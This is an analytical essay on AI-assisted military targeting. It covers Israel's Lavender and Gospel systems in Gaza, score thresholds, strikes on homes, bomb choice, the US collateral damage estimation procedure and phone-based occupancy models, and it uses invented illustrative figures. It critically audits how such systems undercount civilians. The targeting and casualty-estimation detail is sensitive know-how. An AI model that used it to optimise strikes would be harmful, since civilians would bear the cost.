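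The Israeli army also labels buildings, using the term "power targets" for high-rises and public buildings in city centres. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army hit them to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The military said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets, and an air force general said that each attack had a legitimate military target. According to Human Rights Watch, The Gospel reportedly proposes such buildings, but the laws of war have no such category, so each building would have to qualify as a military objective in its own right.

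In previous wars the army had emptied these towers before bombing them. A source who knew the practice well said that the staff who compiled the files therefore assumed that the number of civilians harmed would always be zero. +972 Magazine found that the army had brought down at least two residential high-rises without warning after 7 October, and presumed that they were power targets. If officers reused old files for such strikes, the files' estimate of zero civilian harm no longer held.

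### Lowering the score threshold

B. told Abraham that officers were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days when no target had a high enough rating they "attacked at a lower threshold". Only B. described lowering the threshold on such days. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, a figure Abraham heard from four sources, but that the number changed all the time with the definition of an operative. When the definition was broad, he said, the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The military denied that a kill list existed.

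The invented figures in this table show how lowering a threshold affects accuracy. Suppose officers lower the threshold from 80 to 70.

| Rating (invented figures) | People marked | Militants | Civilians | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 to 79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 40% |
| 70 to 100 | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 24% |

Lowering the threshold nearly doubles the list and more than quadruples the number of civilians on it. Four in ten of the people added (the middle row) are civilians. An officer who sees only the new total might miss this, because accuracy across the whole list falls only from 90 to 76 per cent. Real programs differ in how quickly errors increase as the threshold falls, and the figures for Lavender are unknown. But if the ratings are at all informative, people just below a threshold are less likely to be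 militants than people above it.

Doubt about who a man is also changes the trade-off between the flat and the road. The earlier calculation assumed that he was certainly a fighter. If the chance is only 0.6, as in the middle row, a strike on the flat kills a fighter with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a strike on the road does so with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The man himself now counts as a possible civilian death. The expected deaths become 6.36 at the flat (6 + 0.4 × 0.9) and 1.2 on the road (1 + 0.4 × 0.5). The implied trade-off rate is therefore

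(6.36 − 1.2) ÷ (0.54 − 0.30) = 21.5

civilian deaths for each extra fighter killed, up from 12.5. Nobody has changed the rule about homes. An officer who lowers the threshold on a slow day makes every strike on a home a worse trade, probably without knowing it.

Sylvia similarly concludes, without figures, that a high threshold reduces deaths from mistaken identity and that using a low one could amount to an indiscriminate campaign.

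### The sample that found 90 per cent accuracy

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The system had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved it for general use. After that, officers did not have to examine why Lavender had marked someone. For junior targets, the sources said, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the person was a man, which took about 20 seconds. The military says that an analyst must independently verify every target.

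If one name in ten is wrong, a list of 37,000 contains 3,700 people who are not militants. This is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because it did not strike everyone on the list and analysts in some units would have caught errors. But each wrong name that led to a strike on a home endangered a whole family for no military gain.

The sample was large enough. If it contained 300 names, the sampling error would be about three and a half percentage points either way, which would put the number of wrong names on the full list between roughly 2,500 and 5,000. A larger sample would have narrowed that range but would not have corrected three more serious faults.

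Checking a system's accuracy at one threshold does not establish its accuracy at a lower one. In the table, a random sample from the top row would show 90 per cent accuracy, the same figure as the Israeli check, but it would include none of the 17,000 people rated between 70 and 79. To measure accuracy for them, staff would have to sample that band separately. Abraham reports no second check after the threshold changed.

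The definition of a correct answer is just as important. According to Abraham, the checkers assessed whether a person had an "affiliation with Hamas". A civil defence worker employed by a Hamas-run ministry arguably has one. If the checkers used the engineers' loose definition, they would have counted him as a correct identification, and the true share of militants would have been below 90 per cent.

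An outsider can roughly check the 90 per cent figure against an Israeli estimate, reported by +972 Magazine, that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 names were correct, the list would contain 33,300 militants, more than the whole estimated membership. Even if Lavender had found every member, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 81 per cent. The comparison does not disprove the 90 per cent figure, because the estimate was approximate and Lavender also searched for members of Islamic Jihad, but it gives an auditor a reason to ask how the figure was calculated.

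Accuracy can also fall over time. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. People pass on their phones more often as a war goes on, so a sample from the second week would soon be out of date. According to Abraham, the army also stopped checking whether its strikes on junior targets had killed the right man, which removed the most obvious source of new evidence about errors.

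### Striking people at home

Abraham's sources described a choice that resembled the hypothetical one between the flat and the road. The army systematically attacked marked men in their houses, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. Several sources said no military activity took place in these houses. An officer called A. said, "The system is built to look for them in these situations."

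Targets were easier to find at home because of the way Israel collects data. Nearly everyone in Gaza had a house on record, while no equivalent record exists for a quiet stretch of road. Software could therefore link each name to an address and detect when that person's phone arrived there. Kingsley's account of a common method is similar. When a phone appeared roughly at its owner's home address, a program flagged it and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to work out whether they had found a wanted man. If he seemed to be staying the night, officers could plan a strike.

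Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with the function of "Where's Daddy?" but could not confirm its technical details. The military denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and says it assesses each strike individually. But Kingsley reports that the order of 7 October allowed strikes on ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, "instead of only when they were alone outside". This was a change in a setting and did not require new software.

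Choosing to strike targets at home also influences who dies. +972 Magazine's sources said senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, and The Gospel made it possible to find the homes of relatively junior men instead. A program that sends an alert whenever a marked man comes home will therefore send more alerts about men who still sleep with their families than about commanders underground. The men who are easiest to find this way may be the least important, and their families are the most exposed to the strikes.

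The number of people on the tracking list is another setting. Officers first entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later, one source said, they entered everyone Lavender had marked. Another source told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

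United Nations figures fit these accounts. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. Abraham treats this as evidence of a policy of bombing homes. But strikes on tunnels beneath houses or on whole apartment blocks could produce the same pattern, so the figures alone cannot show what the army was aiming at.

### The case for location certainty

Militaries have good reasons to want certainty about where a target is. Bombing the wrong house kills a family for no military gain. A reliable location also helps commanders meet their duty to verify targets. In a crowded city, a strike on a moving car can kill passers-by whom nobody could have counted beforehand, whereas the target file for a home includes an estimate of how many civilians the strike will kill, according to five of +972 Magazine's sources. A failed attack may also alert the target and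 lead to a second attack.

The military may also have no chance to strike a target on an empty road. Abraham's six sources agreed to some degree with the military that Hamas operates from among civilians and runs tunnels beneath hospitals and schools. Human Rights Watch, though highly critical of the Israeli tools, accepts that the laws of war do not forbid attacking a valid military target at home if the attack meets all the usual requirements. The military says that better information has saved lives and, according to Ynetnews, told the Washington Post that its AI tools have "minimized collateral damage".

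This defence justifies strikes on homes only if the target is there. Three of Abraham's sources had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a family's house and then found that the target was out. Another source had tracked a target to his home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed it at 3 a.m., by which time he had taken his family to another house. Two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley found a similar case from November 2023, in which officers had last checked a money changer's location seven hours before the strike. The bomb killed two women, and the money changer survived. Eight officers told the New York Times that gaps of several hours were common. Amnesty International investigated a 10 October attack on an apartment building that killed 40 people. It found that a Hamas member lived there but was not at home.

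Delay quickly reduces the advantage of striking at home. Suppose that the man in the invented example is at home with probability 0.9 at 8 p.m., and that he has a 6 per cent chance of leaving in each hour that follows. By 3 a.m. the probability has fallen to 0.58. Choosing the flat over the road at that hour would mean about 60 civilian deaths for each extra success, up from 12.5 at 8 p.m. If a rule cancelled any strike more than an hour after the last confirmed location, the rate would never exceed about 14. The maximum age of a location is therefore one of the most important settings to inspect, and one of the easiest to change.

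Phone data creates further doubt. Human Rights Watch considers phones an unreliable proxy for people in a war, and thinks neither cell-tower data nor a phone's own GPS is accurate enough by itself for a precise attack. Three Israeli officers told the New York Times that they could sometimes get much better information by hacking a target's phone to hear who was nearby, see which way he was facing and count how many floors he had climbed. But early in the war, officers often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking men.

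Other testimony suggests that the army did not always insist on certainty. One of +972 Magazine's sources described attacks based on a "wide cellular pinpointing", often because finding a more accurate location would have taken a little more work. B. recalled the army taking down four buildings when it knew that the target was in one of them. These practices fit an aim of striking as many targets as possible with the analysts available much better than an aim of being certain about location, and Sylvia reads the evidence the same way.

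That conclusion depends on the accounts of officers who came forward partly because these strikes troubled them, and who may remember the failures best. Nobody has published the share of strikes on homes in which the target was absent. The defence of location certainty would still hold if that share were 2 per cent, at least as an argument about hitting the right place, but not if it were 30 per cent.

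### Cheap bombs for junior targets

Once a man and a house have been selected, someone has to choose a bomb. Three sources told Abraham that the army killed junior militants marked by Lavender only with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said an officer called C., but he also said that attacks "usually" used unguided bombs, so there may have been exceptions. Unguided bombs typically brought down the whole house on everyone inside.

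Suppose the man's flat is one of three in a small building. Suppose also that a guided bomb that destroys only his floor would kill 6 civilians on average, and an unguided bomb that flattens the building would kill 16. An officer who chooses the unguided bomb accepts 10 more expected deaths to save one guided bomb. The target's low rank makes this worse, because it lowers the military value of killing him and, under the reported rule, raises the number of civilians who die with him.

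A side effect of the rule was that a junior militant's neighbours were safer in a high-rise than in a building of two or three storeys. One source explained that the army would not strike a junior militant who lived in a high-rise, because that would have required a precise and costly "floor bomb".

The military, by contrast, says that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and that aircraft systems calculate the release point precisely. It also says that the clear majority of its munitions are guided. US intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45 per cent were unguided, according to a CNN report that Abraham cites, which would make the guided majority a narrow one. The estimate covers all targets, so it does not indicate which bombs the army used on junior ones.

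Kingsley offers another explanation for the unguided bombs. Two officers said that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones, and pilots had to do without. This fits with Abraham's account, since an army short of kits might well reserve them for important targets. An auditor could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the air force used unguided bombs on junior targets in October, before the shortage.

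A guided bomb can be as destructive as an unguided one. Kingsley describes a strike on 10 October 2023 on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, with a one-ton bomb that the New York Times judged to be guided. The bomb flattened a three-storey building and, according to al-Najjar's brother, killed him and 20 members of his family. Bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks of the war. The military says it needs heavy bombs to reach tunnels, but two senior officials said the air force also used one-ton bombs where smaller ones would have killed the target. An audit should therefore record a bomb's size as well as its guidance.

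Software may influence this choice too. According to IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, the Israeli military first used a program called Fire Factory in combat in 2021, to plan air strikes quickly. Elliott cites two Israeli academics who describe it as combining target development with capabilities analysis, which the US manual treats as separate phases. Elliott considers the merger dangerous because the staff who carry out strikes should not also shape the list of people to kill. Cox disagrees, saying that intelligence and operations staff work closely together for good reason and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. Whichever of them is right about how to organise staff, an auditor would still have to find out whether the program ranks bombs by cost, by expected deaths or by both.

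The sources disagree about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer, E., told Abraham that it went on for only the first week or two of the war. But others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and that officers began tracking everyone on them a few weeks later. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants had largely ended before the most permissive settings took effect, and Lavender may have caused fewer deaths than the other accounts imply. Dated strike records would settle this. E. said the army stopped these strikes mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

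## Checking how civilians are counted

So far the expected civilian deaths have been given as 6 at the flat and 1 on the road. In practice, someone has to estimate them before each strike, and no objective can give weight to people the estimate leaves out. US staff follow a written procedure, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which covers everything from the list of protected buildings to the worksheet for the final sum. The military may have since replaced this edition.

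The procedure requires staff to answer five questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties do they expect? Would that harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

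### The no-strike list

Each regional US command keeps a no-strike list of places that the law of war or US policy protects from attack. Staff must check every target against the latest version. They also use the list to find protected places near a target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort these places into two categories. Category I contains the most sensitive, including hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes private homes, hotels, markets, power lines, police stations, civil defence buildings and money changers' offices. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Staff then add a second, "hostile" code to its database record, and the command can take it off the list and approve an attack.

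The man's flat from the earlier example belongs to Category II. Staff start a list by searching the database for a core set of codes, which covers hospitals and schools but not homes, so the search may miss an ordinary block of flats. If it does, an analyst has to find the block on aerial or satellite images. Under the rules, the analyst must not ignore any building unless it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house with no roof.

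The images should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. People in a war can turn a warehouse into a shelter in an afternoon, though images that old may be adequate for finding buildings. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises the same issue. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connects it with the debate over AI targeting. Schools are in Category I, so an investigator would want to know whether the school was on the list, what code it had, and when someone last checked the entry.

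### The five levels and the hazard area

To find out who is in danger, staff draw a hazard area around the point where the bomb should land, or around the outline of the target. The area extends outward by the *collateral effects radius*, which they look up in a table for the weapon. The radius combines the reach of the blast and fragments with an allowance for error. Engineers calculate this allowance from the weapon's miss distance and the error in the target's coordinates, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If nine bombs in ten land within 6 metres of the aim point, and the coordinates are accurate to within 8 metres nine times in ten, the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres.

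This allowance is unrelated to location certainty. An analyst can know a bedroom's coordinates to within a metre without knowing whether the targeted man is in it.

Staff work through up to five levels and stop as soon as the hazard area contains no civilian object.

| Level | What staff test | What follows if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single radius meant to cover any conventional US weapon | Forces may use almost any weapon |
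| 2 | The largest radius for guided weapons of a given type | Forces may use any guided weapon of that type |
| 3 | The radius of a particular warhead, fuze and method of delivery | Forces must use that warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The warhead's effect on nearby buildings if it explodes underground or inside the target | Forces must, with few exceptions, set the fuze accordingly |
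| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | Forces may attack, sometimes only at certain hours |

Each level restricts the attackers more than the one before and assesses the danger in more detail. Some targets need a Level 5 estimate whatever the results of the earlier levels. They include *dual-use* buildings, which have military and civilian functions, and places where the enemy is holding civilians as shields.

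People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At Levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If 40 people are standing just beyond that line and each has a 5 per cent chance, two serious wounds are expected, but the estimate is low and nobody calculates a casualty figure. A slide in the Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) puts "NO" against casualties for each of the first four levels. A commander who had seen only that slide could easily think that a low estimate meant no casualties were expected.

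### From floor space to casualties

At Level 5, staff calculate a figure for each building or open space in the hazard area:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for open spaces. A neighbouring building has a factor of 1 if any part of it is in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if it reaches only into the outer half. Staff add up the results, along with any civilians held as shields and any specialist estimates for floods or toxic clouds, and round up to a whole number. They do this separately for day, night, and special events such as a religious festival.

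In an invented example, a three-storey block beside the target is 50 feet long and 40 feet wide. It has 6,000 square feet of floor, half of it inside the hazard area. The table in this example gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day.

| Position of the block (invented figures) | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the outer half of the radius | 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 3 | 3 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.125, rounded up to 2 |
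| Partly in the inner half | 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 | 3 × 1.5 × 1 = 4.5, rounded up to 5 |

Moving the aim point a few feet can therefore quadruple the night figure or cut it to a quarter. An auditor should recalculate estimates that place a building only just in the outer half.

The densities matter at least as much. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces them for the regional commands, based on what is culturally normal for each kind of building. The density table in the public instruction is blank, so outsiders can check the formula but not the numbers that go into it. Staff can replace a density with a better figure if they have watched the building and know its *pattern of life*, meaning who comes and goes and when. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this figure is valid only while staff keep the observations up to date.

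A building where a fighter sleeps and families live would presumably count as dual-use. Staff should then count everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty, unless they have more specific intelligence. Under the earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), staff without a specific intelligence estimate had to count everyone in a dual-use building, however little of it was in the hazard area. The 2015 edition lets them count only the affected share. For a large building holding 40 people, with a quarter of it in the hazard area, the estimate falls from 40 to 10. The newer rule may well be more accurate for an office complex the size of a city block, but it is less cautious if the rest of the building collapses.

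How buildings and people are classified also affects the count. If a commander decides that a building has only a military function, it is no longer dual-use. The count also excludes civilians who deliberately place themselves in the way of an attack, because the US military regards them as taking part in hostilities, but staff must still count people whose status as shields is unknown. The figure covers casualties, which the 2009 edition explains as people "injured/killed", so it is not directly comparable with a death toll.

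The method has safety margins for the effects of bombs but no comparable margin for the number of people inside buildings. Engineers round the radii up and assume the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead, and the analyst can choose to treat all nearby buildings as if they were as weak as the weakest. But if the true density of people is three times the figure in the table, the estimate is too low by a factor of three, and rounding up at the end barely reduces the error.

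### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about all this. They describe casualty analysis as "not an exact science" and tell staff never to present the result as a precise casualty count. They also list what the method cannot cover:

- Weapons that malfunction or miss for unknown reasons.
- Passers-by and passing cars whose presence staff cannot predict.
- Secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel.
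- Many weapons that crews aim directly, such as tank guns and helicopter rockets, for which staff need not make this kind of estimate at all.

The 2009 edition's list of limits omits the warning about secondary explosions. Such explosions may have contributed to deaths in Gaza in October 2024, when an Israeli strike on a hospital compound sheltering thousands of displaced people started a fire that burned several of them to death. Kingsley reports that, according to Israeli officials, the missile was aimed at a Hamas command centre and probably set off munitions that Hamas stored there. If they were right, an estimate based only on the missile's own radius would have missed the cause of those deaths.

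The casualty total includes only some of the effects that take days or weeks. If a strike could release toxic chemicals or flood a valley, specialists estimate the casualties and staff add them to the total. But the worksheet has no line for a patient who dies because a hospital loses power. If an attack will unavoidably damage a civilian power line and threatens nothing else, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to record the estimate as low.

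The casualty figure also leaves out a more basic risk, that of hitting the wrong target. Positive identification is the first step in the procedure, but someone else does it. The analyst only confirms that it has been done, and then estimates casualties on the assumption that the target is the right one. Yet a footnote to the 2015 instruction states that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". Counting the neighbours carefully would not have protected someone whom Lavender wrongly marked as a militant.

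### Whether anyone asks about another time or place

Staff begin this work after someone has proposed a target, and usually a place. At Level 5 they consider the time of day only to keep the estimate from exceeding the casualty cut-off value, above which a strike needs higher approval. Suppose the cut-off is 5. With the block in the inner half of the radius, the estimates are 12 by night and 5 by day, so staff mark the target "Day attack only". (The "Night time attack only" label in the Tripoli scenario belongs to the same system.) With the block in the outer half, the estimates are 3 by night and 2 by day. Both are under the cut-off, so staff add no restriction, and the pilot may attack at night even though waiting for daylight would be expected to spare one person.

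No step requires staff to ask whether they could attack a man somewhere else. The question about alternatives covers only a different weapon or way of attacking. Staff can save lives by moving the aim point, changing the fuze or choosing the direction from which the bomb arrives, but they would still be attacking the man in his flat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do advise studying patterns of life to avoid gatherings of civilians "when possible". They also say that the method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target. An analyst who wants to wait until the man drives to work will need another argument, such as the legal duty of precaution.

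If someone does propose striking the man on the road, the procedure lets staff draw the weapon's radius around each building along his route instead of around the car. The estimate is low wherever the car is outside all these circles, so the resulting map shows where a strike would endanger the fewest residents. Automating this would be fairly easy, but someone would have to request it.

The two estimates also count civilians differently. The figure for the flat includes the people who live nearby, while the figure for the road leaves out any passers-by whom staff could not predict. In the invented example, the road would probably score 0 when the true average is 1. The implied trade-off rate for choosing the flat would then appear to be 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15, instead of 12.5. This error makes the road look less harmful than it is, and a lawyer defending the strike on the flat would be right to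 point it out.

When a target appears suddenly, such as a wanted man who has just come home, even this much analysis may not happen. Forward observers or aircrew can instead make a *field estimate*, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method that can increase risk, and they normally do not allow it to include Level 4 analysis.

### The phone model used in Gaza

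Israeli officers had a harder time counting civilians in late 2023 because much of Gaza's population had fled, leaving pre-war figures for each building badly out of date. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the New York Times how officers routinely estimated the number of people left, and Kingsley explains the method.

The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each from the signals reaching mobile phone towers, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, and worked out what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that the residents of any one building had left at the same rate as the neighbourhood. In its simplest form, the calculation is

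people in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still there

This method is quick and does not require surveillance of the building itself, which was common in earlier Israeli campaigns. It might be quite good for deciding where to send food, but it has several faults as a way to count the people in one house.

A phone can stop working even though its owner hasn't left. Suppose half of a sector's residents remain, but power cuts mean that only 40 per cent of their phones still work. Phone use will then be 20 per cent of the pre-war level (0.5 × 0.4). If officers take that as the share of residents remaining, they will expect about 3 people in a house that had 16, whereas the sector's true share would give 8. It is unknown whether the military corrected for this.

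Tower signals can also put a phone in the wrong neighbourhood, which raises the count in some places and lowers it in others. Suppose a crowded sector has 5,000 phones, an emptied one beside it has 500, and the military assigns a tenth of each sector's phones to the other. The emptied sector then appears to have 950 phones, nearly twice the true number, while the crowded one appears to have 4,550. Errors of this kind undercount people in crowded sectors, where the danger is greatest.

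The third fault is that the model assumes the remaining residents are spread evenly across houses, but people in a war crowd together, as three officers pointed out. If a sector has 100 houses that each had 16 residents, and 20 per cent of the people remain, the model estimates 3.2 people per house. If those 320 people have all gathered in ten houses, each of the ten holds 32 and the other 90 are empty. The model's total for the sector is still correct, and its errors for individual houses would cancel out on average if the air force picked houses at random. But an officer looking for a man at home with his family will choose an occupied house, which holds ten times as many people as the model estimates.

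### The Malaka house

On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike hit a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, and dozens of relatives had since moved in. According to two surviving brothers, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, 52 people were on the lower two floors when the bomb fell. At least 42 of them died.

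By then most of the neighbourhood's residents had left. If 20 per cent remained (an illustrative figure), the formula would have given 16 × 0.2 = 3.2, or about 3 people. The military's own estimate for this strike is not public, but Kingsley also concludes that the formula would have given only a handful. Even if the military had assumed that nobody had left the area, the result would have been 16. The formula would have given 52 only if phone use in the sector had been more than three times its pre-war level.

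A US analyst using a standard density table might have come a little closer by accident. A table of normal occupancy doesn't subtract people who flee, so it might have given about 16 for a house like this. That would still have been less than a third of the true number, and the analyst could have learned of the rest only from information about the house itself.

Officers did sometimes look for such information, and could trace the phones of a building's other known residents, which might take more than an hour. On that day the method could have made things worse, because phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike and a search for the family's phones might have found nobody at home. When the network is down, the number of people inside should be treated as unknown, but a program that counts anyone without a phone signal as absent will report an empty house.

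The two brothers are survivors who lost close relatives, and their figures are hard to check in wartime. However, they gave the New York Times a family tree with names, backgrounds and photographs. Hazem Malaka said most of the dead never entered the official toll because their bodies stayed under the rubble and never reached a hospital. A military that checked its estimate against hospital records would therefore also have undercounted the deaths.

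### Hours between the estimate and the strike

Even an accurate count of civilians can be out of date by the time of a strike. The gaps of several hours that made it uncertain whether a target was still at home also made the count of everyone else in the building less reliable. The estimate does not include a family that arrives for the night after the officer has finished it. The Israeli air force was supposed to recheck whether civilians were present, but Kingsley reports that it did not always do so.

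Urgency is a reasonable excuse for a rough count of civilians when the target is a commander who is about to move. It is a weaker excuse when the target is a tunnel, because the tunnel will normally still be there the next day, although the fighters inside may have left.

From November 2023, senior officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise assessments, according to two senior US military officials. Israeli air force analysts spent November and December urging colleagues to use drones more often to look for civilians. Internal assessments recorded that little or no action followed for at least several weeks. The Israeli military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model, but said in general terms that its methods, including its use of digital technologies, complied with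 the law.

These warnings matter to an auditor because they show when the military learned the number was unreliable. Before the warnings, an officer might have believed in good faith that 3 meant roughly 3, but that is much harder to say of one who heard them and kept using the number.

### Why a heavier weight cannot repair a bad count

Suppose engineers respond to the criticism in the earlier sections by adding civilian deaths to the objective with a weight of 0.1, so that 10 expected deaths cancel out one success. With correct figures, the flat scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the road 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the program proposes the road. Now suppose the occupancy model estimates that there are 2 people in the flat instead of 6. The flat then scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the program proposes bombing it.

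Anyone who audited only the formula would approve of it. The implied trade-off rate calculated from the program's own records would be (2 − 1) ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 deaths per extra success, but the true rate is still 12.5.

Engineers could correct for low estimates by raising the weight on civilian deaths only if every estimate were too low by the same factor. If that factor were three, they could triple the weight. But the error varies from house to house. In the Malaka case, the illustrative estimate was too low by a factor of 16, while the estimates for the empty houses nearby would have been too high. A weight large enough to protect the crowded house would also rule out strikes on houses with nobody in them. If the estimate is zero, raising the weight has no effect, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Even with a weight at which one death cancels one whole success, an "empty" flat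 would still score 0.9.

Random error can also make a program underestimate harm, even if the errors average out. If ten possible strike locations each have 6 civilians, and the estimates range from 2 to 10 with an average of 6, a program set to minimise harm will choose the location with an estimate of 2, putting 6 people in danger. The harder the program searches for locations with few civilians, the more often it will find ones where the count is too low. Statisticians call this the *optimiser's curse*. The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average in proportion to how unreliable it is, which requires a record of how unreliable past estimates were.

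A cap fails for the same reason. An estimate of 3 for the Malaka house would have been under a limit of 5 as well as a limit of 20.

### How US estimates compare with outcomes

Nobody appears to have published a strike-by-strike comparison of US casualty estimates with the number of people killed or injured. The US military should have much of the material for one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a separate assessment of collateral damage after an attack, and they require analysts to put their assumptions in the target's electronic folder. With both records for a few hundred strikes, an auditor could check whether strikes expected to cause 3 casualties caused about 3 on average. According to officers, the Israeli military rarely tried to count the dead after a strike, so it could not have made this check for most of its strikes.

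Annual totals are a poor substitute for comparing estimated civilian deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That figure excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Without the matching estimates, nobody outside the military can tell whether 153 was more or fewer than staff had expected.

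The best outside figures on the effect of new technology come from Somalia, where US forces introduced computer vision from Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven system, in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers, which Airwars compiled:

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
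|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike. We can't safely attribute either part to the software, because shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

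*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If the database linked strikes to later findings about civilian harm, the Pentagon has given up the evidence it would need to test the assistant.

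### The case for AI-assisted counts

Software could arguably count civilians better than these methods do. Most of the failures in Gaza were partly due to a lack of time. Officers knew how to trace residents' phones, and analysts wanted more drone footage, but there were too many targets and too few people. A program could check every known phone linked to a building in seconds. It could also process days of video and count the people entering and leaving. It might detect dozens of relatives carrying mattresses into a house, which a model of the whole neighbourhood could not do.

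Software could also fill gaps in the US procedure. It could check for passing cars and pedestrians just before a weapon's release, recalculate the casualty figure when a strike is delayed by an hour, and alert an analyst that a building in a 90-day-old image now has tents beside it. It could compare the flat with each stretch of the man's route, which no analyst has time to do by hand for every target. It could also report a range of possible casualties. For the Malaka house, a commander would have learned far more from "about 3, but possibly more than 50" than from "3".

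The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence of a benefit in Somalia. That software was early and today's systems are far more capable, but better image recognition does not enable a camera to record through a roof, and footage of the front door will not show people who have been sheltering indoors for days.

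Engineers would also need buildings with a known number of occupants to train and test the software. In Gaza the military seldom collected that number, even after a strike. Peacetime data is easier to get, but peacetime homes do not hold 52 people. Software trained on that data could repeat the phone model's error while producing estimates that look more precise.

An auditor should therefore count the people in a sample of buildings by an independent method and compare the results with what the software reported beforehand. The sample should include crowded shelters and areas with no phone signal. The error in the fullest buildings would matter more than the average error across the sample.

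## Checking the limits on civilian deaths

A military can settle in advance who decides whether an expected number of civilian deaths is too high. US forces did this with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, the decision on a strike expected to exceed the NCV could go to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president. If the estimate was within the NCV, the officer in charge could decide alone.

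Lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether a limit on expected civilian deaths only determines who decides on a strike or also influences the decision. The answer matters most when software proposes targets without counting civilians, because the limit may then be the only point at which the number of expected deaths can delay a strike.

### The US limit, 2001 to 2018

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the number to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar with four people. Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, was sure the four were bodyguards. The air commander, Charles Wald, wanted to strike, but a lawyer at Central Command in Florida told him he could not, because nobody could prove who they were. Omar drove away, and the drone crew lost him.

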